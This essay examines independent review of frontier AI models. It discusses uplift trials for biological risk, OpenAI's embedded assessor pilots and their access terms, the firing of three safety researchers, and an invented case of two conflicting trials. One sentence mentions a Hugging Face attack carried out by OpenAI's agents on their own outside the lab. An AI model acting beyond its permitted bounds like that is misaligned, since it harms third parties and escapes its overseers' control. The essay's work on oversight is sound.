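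Rodriguez and colleagues traced part of the low success rate to bad advice from the AI models, and found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. The low success rate is therefore less reassuring about newer models than it first seemed. They could discover this only because they had the notebooks and the conversations with the AI. Readers of a two-page summary of a secret trial could not have found the problem.

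Companies' own trials are often smaller. Reflection tested whether its model Beam helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. Reflection reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that people using Beam scored lower, but that the result was not statistically significant and the study covered only one pathogen. Even a large trial of this design could show only that Beam adds little to an existing danger, since both models might be dangerous. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for inadequate samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods that prevent comparison.

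Hacking is easier to test. An evaluator can set up a computer and watch whether a model breaks in, which needs no volunteers and harms nobody. The Hugging Face attack accidentally showed what OpenAI's agents could do by themselves outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show how much the same models would help an unskilled person.

### Who picks the assessors

OpenAI has largely set the terms of its own review. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the company published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, including allowing time to fix problems before findings are published. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named the four groups it had chosen: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

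Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the conditions. The six-week pilot starts in December:

- OpenAI must approve the staff whom Transluce sends, and can screen them for problems of security, confidentiality and conflict of interest.
- Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.
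- OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if these meaningfully affected its conclusions.
- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- OpenAI provides computing and workspace but no payment.

Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research has a larger assignment, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the group's right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one large training run.

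In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of groups but thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, which is evidence of its independence, but an assessor that might later sell itself to the company it reviews has a conflict of interest.

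Congress sometimes took the choice of reviewer away from the nuclear laboratories, as when it ordered the NNSA to bring in JASON. AI law has not yet gone that far. Charnock and colleagues note that an Illinois law requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it. The European Union's code of practice asks signatories to use qualified, independent outside evaluators. Under both, the company still hires the auditor or evaluator.

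### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, reported that the alleged violations included sharing material with an outside AI safety organisation.

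The researchers gave their side in a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to keep it possible to monitor AI systems, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

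Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can pass on something a company was entitled to protect, and managers can punish that breach more harshly because they dislike the researcher's views. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policies to judge. METR presumably knows what it received from Korbak, but its agreements with OpenAI may limit what it can say.

The dismissals may discourage other employees, whichever side is right. Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, reported that the three warned of a "chilling" effect. An employee who has watched the main contact for an outside investigation lose his job will probably be more careful with the next assessor. Apollo's contract also bars it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish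 it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo is allowed to say so.

The researchers got their complaint to OpenAI's overseers and the public within days, whereas Roy Woodruff's two letters of correction never left Livermore. But the researchers had already lost their jobs. Transluce's pilot has a safer route, because its full, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This resembles the rule that nobody may edit a laboratory director's letter to the President. But the committee belongs to OpenAI's own foundation, and the agreement does not provide for sending the findings to a government.

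### Models that change before the review is finished

The W76 warhead stayed essentially the same throughout its long double examination by Los Alamos and Livermore. The biology trial ended in August 2025, its results appeared in February 2026, and the re-examination of its records followed in November. By then, companies had replaced the models used in the trial.

In one way, an AI model is easier to study than a warhead. A saved version doesn't corrode, and reviewers can run it thousands of times or give identical copies to several teams. They could settle many disputes about an old model this way, but they can't assume the answer still holds after the company trains a new version or gives the old one better tools.

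For this reason Charnock and colleagues want assessors to work inside companies continuously and to study versions saved during training as well as the finished model. Bad behaviour visible halfway through training can leave no visible trace by the end. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI fits badly with this aim. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about released models, so the public may hear least about the newest systems.

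### Proposals for outside review

The plan by Charnock and colleagues is the most detailed of the recent proposals. Assessors would get the same access as employees who do similar work, and a company that refused a request would have to explain why. The assessors would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information but not unwelcome findings, and the assessors would say whether the redactions mattered to their conclusions. One senior employee would be accountable for the company's response. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board and, if the board didn't resolve them, to a government body.

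The cited precedents are inspections of nuclear power plants, banks, and food and drug factories, along with international nuclear safeguards. These inspectors usually have legal powers and mostly check whether an organisation follows known rules. Livermore's teams do something harder when they recalculate how a rival laboratory's warhead would perform. An AI company could pass a factory-style inspection even if everyone involved underestimated what its model can do.

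A panel of cleared reviewers would suit findings that even a non-profit group is not allowed to see, such as whether a model reveals nuclear weapons secrets. For other hazards, Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting the assessors, supervising them on company premises and limiting what they take away. That would protect most company secrets without classifying the whole subject.

Better reporting would help even where nobody gets new access. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term because the term doesn't specify the study's design, the quantity being estimated or the direction of the effect. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes measuring the advantage that a determined user gains from AI over using existing documents, search engines and ordinary software. With such reporting, a company that announced "no significant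 uplift" would have to say what baseline it used, which users the finding covers and how large an effect its trial could have missed, none of which would help anyone cause harm.

### Three objections

Sceptics can object that commercial interest will corrupt any review that a company permits. A bad finding could delay a product worth billions, and a company can withhold almost anything embarrassing by calling it intellectual property. Review found real faults at the nuclear laboratories even though they also had budgets to protect. But the laboratories were not selling a commercial product, and the government could compel them to open their files. Voluntary access is most likely to fail when a finding would be expensive for the company, so a legal right of access would be worth much more than a company's promise to provide it.

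There are also few qualified reviewers, and the same names keep appearing. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, investigated the Hugging Face attack, will assess OpenAI's training, and employs a senior author of the biology trial. Specialists who know each other this well may share assumptions. Recruiting people from outside AI would partly address this. People who understood the laboratory work found the mistake about the DNA fragments when they read the notebooks, just as an outsider found the mathematical error at Sandia.

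Capture is harder to prevent. Even an assessor who takes no money from a company needs its goodwill to be invited back the next year. Apollo Research had already done several joint projects with OpenAI, which gave it useful experience and a relationship to protect. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing the terms in advance and imposing a cooling-off period, so that assessors cannot go straight to work for a developer they have reviewed. These rules would reduce the pressure, but losing a client matters less to an assessor who works for several companies and a government, or who has a permanent job elsewhere, as JASON's members do.

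### An invented disagreement

Suppose a company wants to release a new model, and two teams secretly test whether it helps novices with a dangerous task. (All figures here are invented.) One team works for the company and the other for a government institute. Each recruits 80 novices, gives the model to half of them, and asks all 80 to do a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. Neither team sees the other's results until both have submitted their own.

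In the company's trial, 6 of the 40 people with the model succeed, against 4 of the 40 without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about 37 per cent of the time. In the institute's trial, 14 of 40 succeed with the model and 4 of 40 without it, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The company concludes that the model is safe to release, and the institute concludes it is dangerous.

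A red team from neither group then goes through both sets of records and finds that the institute's markers knew who had used the model. When other markers grade the work without knowing this, the institute's 14 successes fall to 11, and the chance figure rises to about 4 per cent. The red team also finds that the company left the model's safety filter on while the institute turned it off, so the company measured how much its product helps an ordinary user, and the institute measured how much the model could help someone who had got past the filter.

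Next, an outside panel of five examines the trials. Its statistician calculates that the institute's corrected figures are consistent with anything from almost no effect to an eightfold increase in success. Its chemist points out that both teams gave the novices only two days, so neither learned what a patient person could do in two months. Four members conclude that the unfiltered model probably gives real help, while the fifth thinks the evidence is too weak to say.

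The heads of both teams and the panel's chair each sign a letter to the responsible minister and the company's board, and the fifth member attaches a dissent. The company may add comments but cannot edit the letters. The panel then publishes a summary with the number of successes in each group, the state of the filter, the reviewers' names, the four-to-one split and a description of what it has withheld.

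| Step | What officials gain | What the public gains |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tests | A warning that the answer depends on how the test is done | Nothing yet |
| Red team | A corrected figure, and the reason the teams disagreed | Nothing yet |
| Outside panel | The range of possible effects, and a weakness common to both trials | Nothing yet |
| Signed letters | Each view in its author's words, including the dissent | Named people who would have to answer for a false account |
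| Public summary | Critics who may spot something the panel missed | Figures to recalculate, and proof that reviewers disagreed |

The minister now has to judge whether the filter is strong and whether anyone could steal the model, which is a narrower question than whether the model is dangerous. The company's trial is more relevant if the filter is strong and nobody can steal the model, and the institute's is more relevant if either is doubtful. Neither team tested the filter against a determined attacker, so the minister might ask for that test first.

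The public could repeat the statistician's calculation from the published counts and see that neither "safe" nor "dangerous" was well established. But they could not check whether the harmless task resembled the hazardous one, because describing the resemblance might reveal how to do the hazardous task. They would have to trust the chemist about this, but they would at least know the chemist's name and employer.

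A one-line announcement that independent experts had reviewed the model and supported its release would have left out nearly all of this. The company might have thought that summary fair, since the panel found no proof of danger in the product as sold.

Speed would be the hardest part to get right. If the whole sequence took six months, the company might already be selling a successor. The red team could send the minister an early warning as soon as it found that the filter explained much of the disagreement, and the panel could send its full letter later. Both teams could then give the successor the same task, with blind marking and allowing two months instead of two days.
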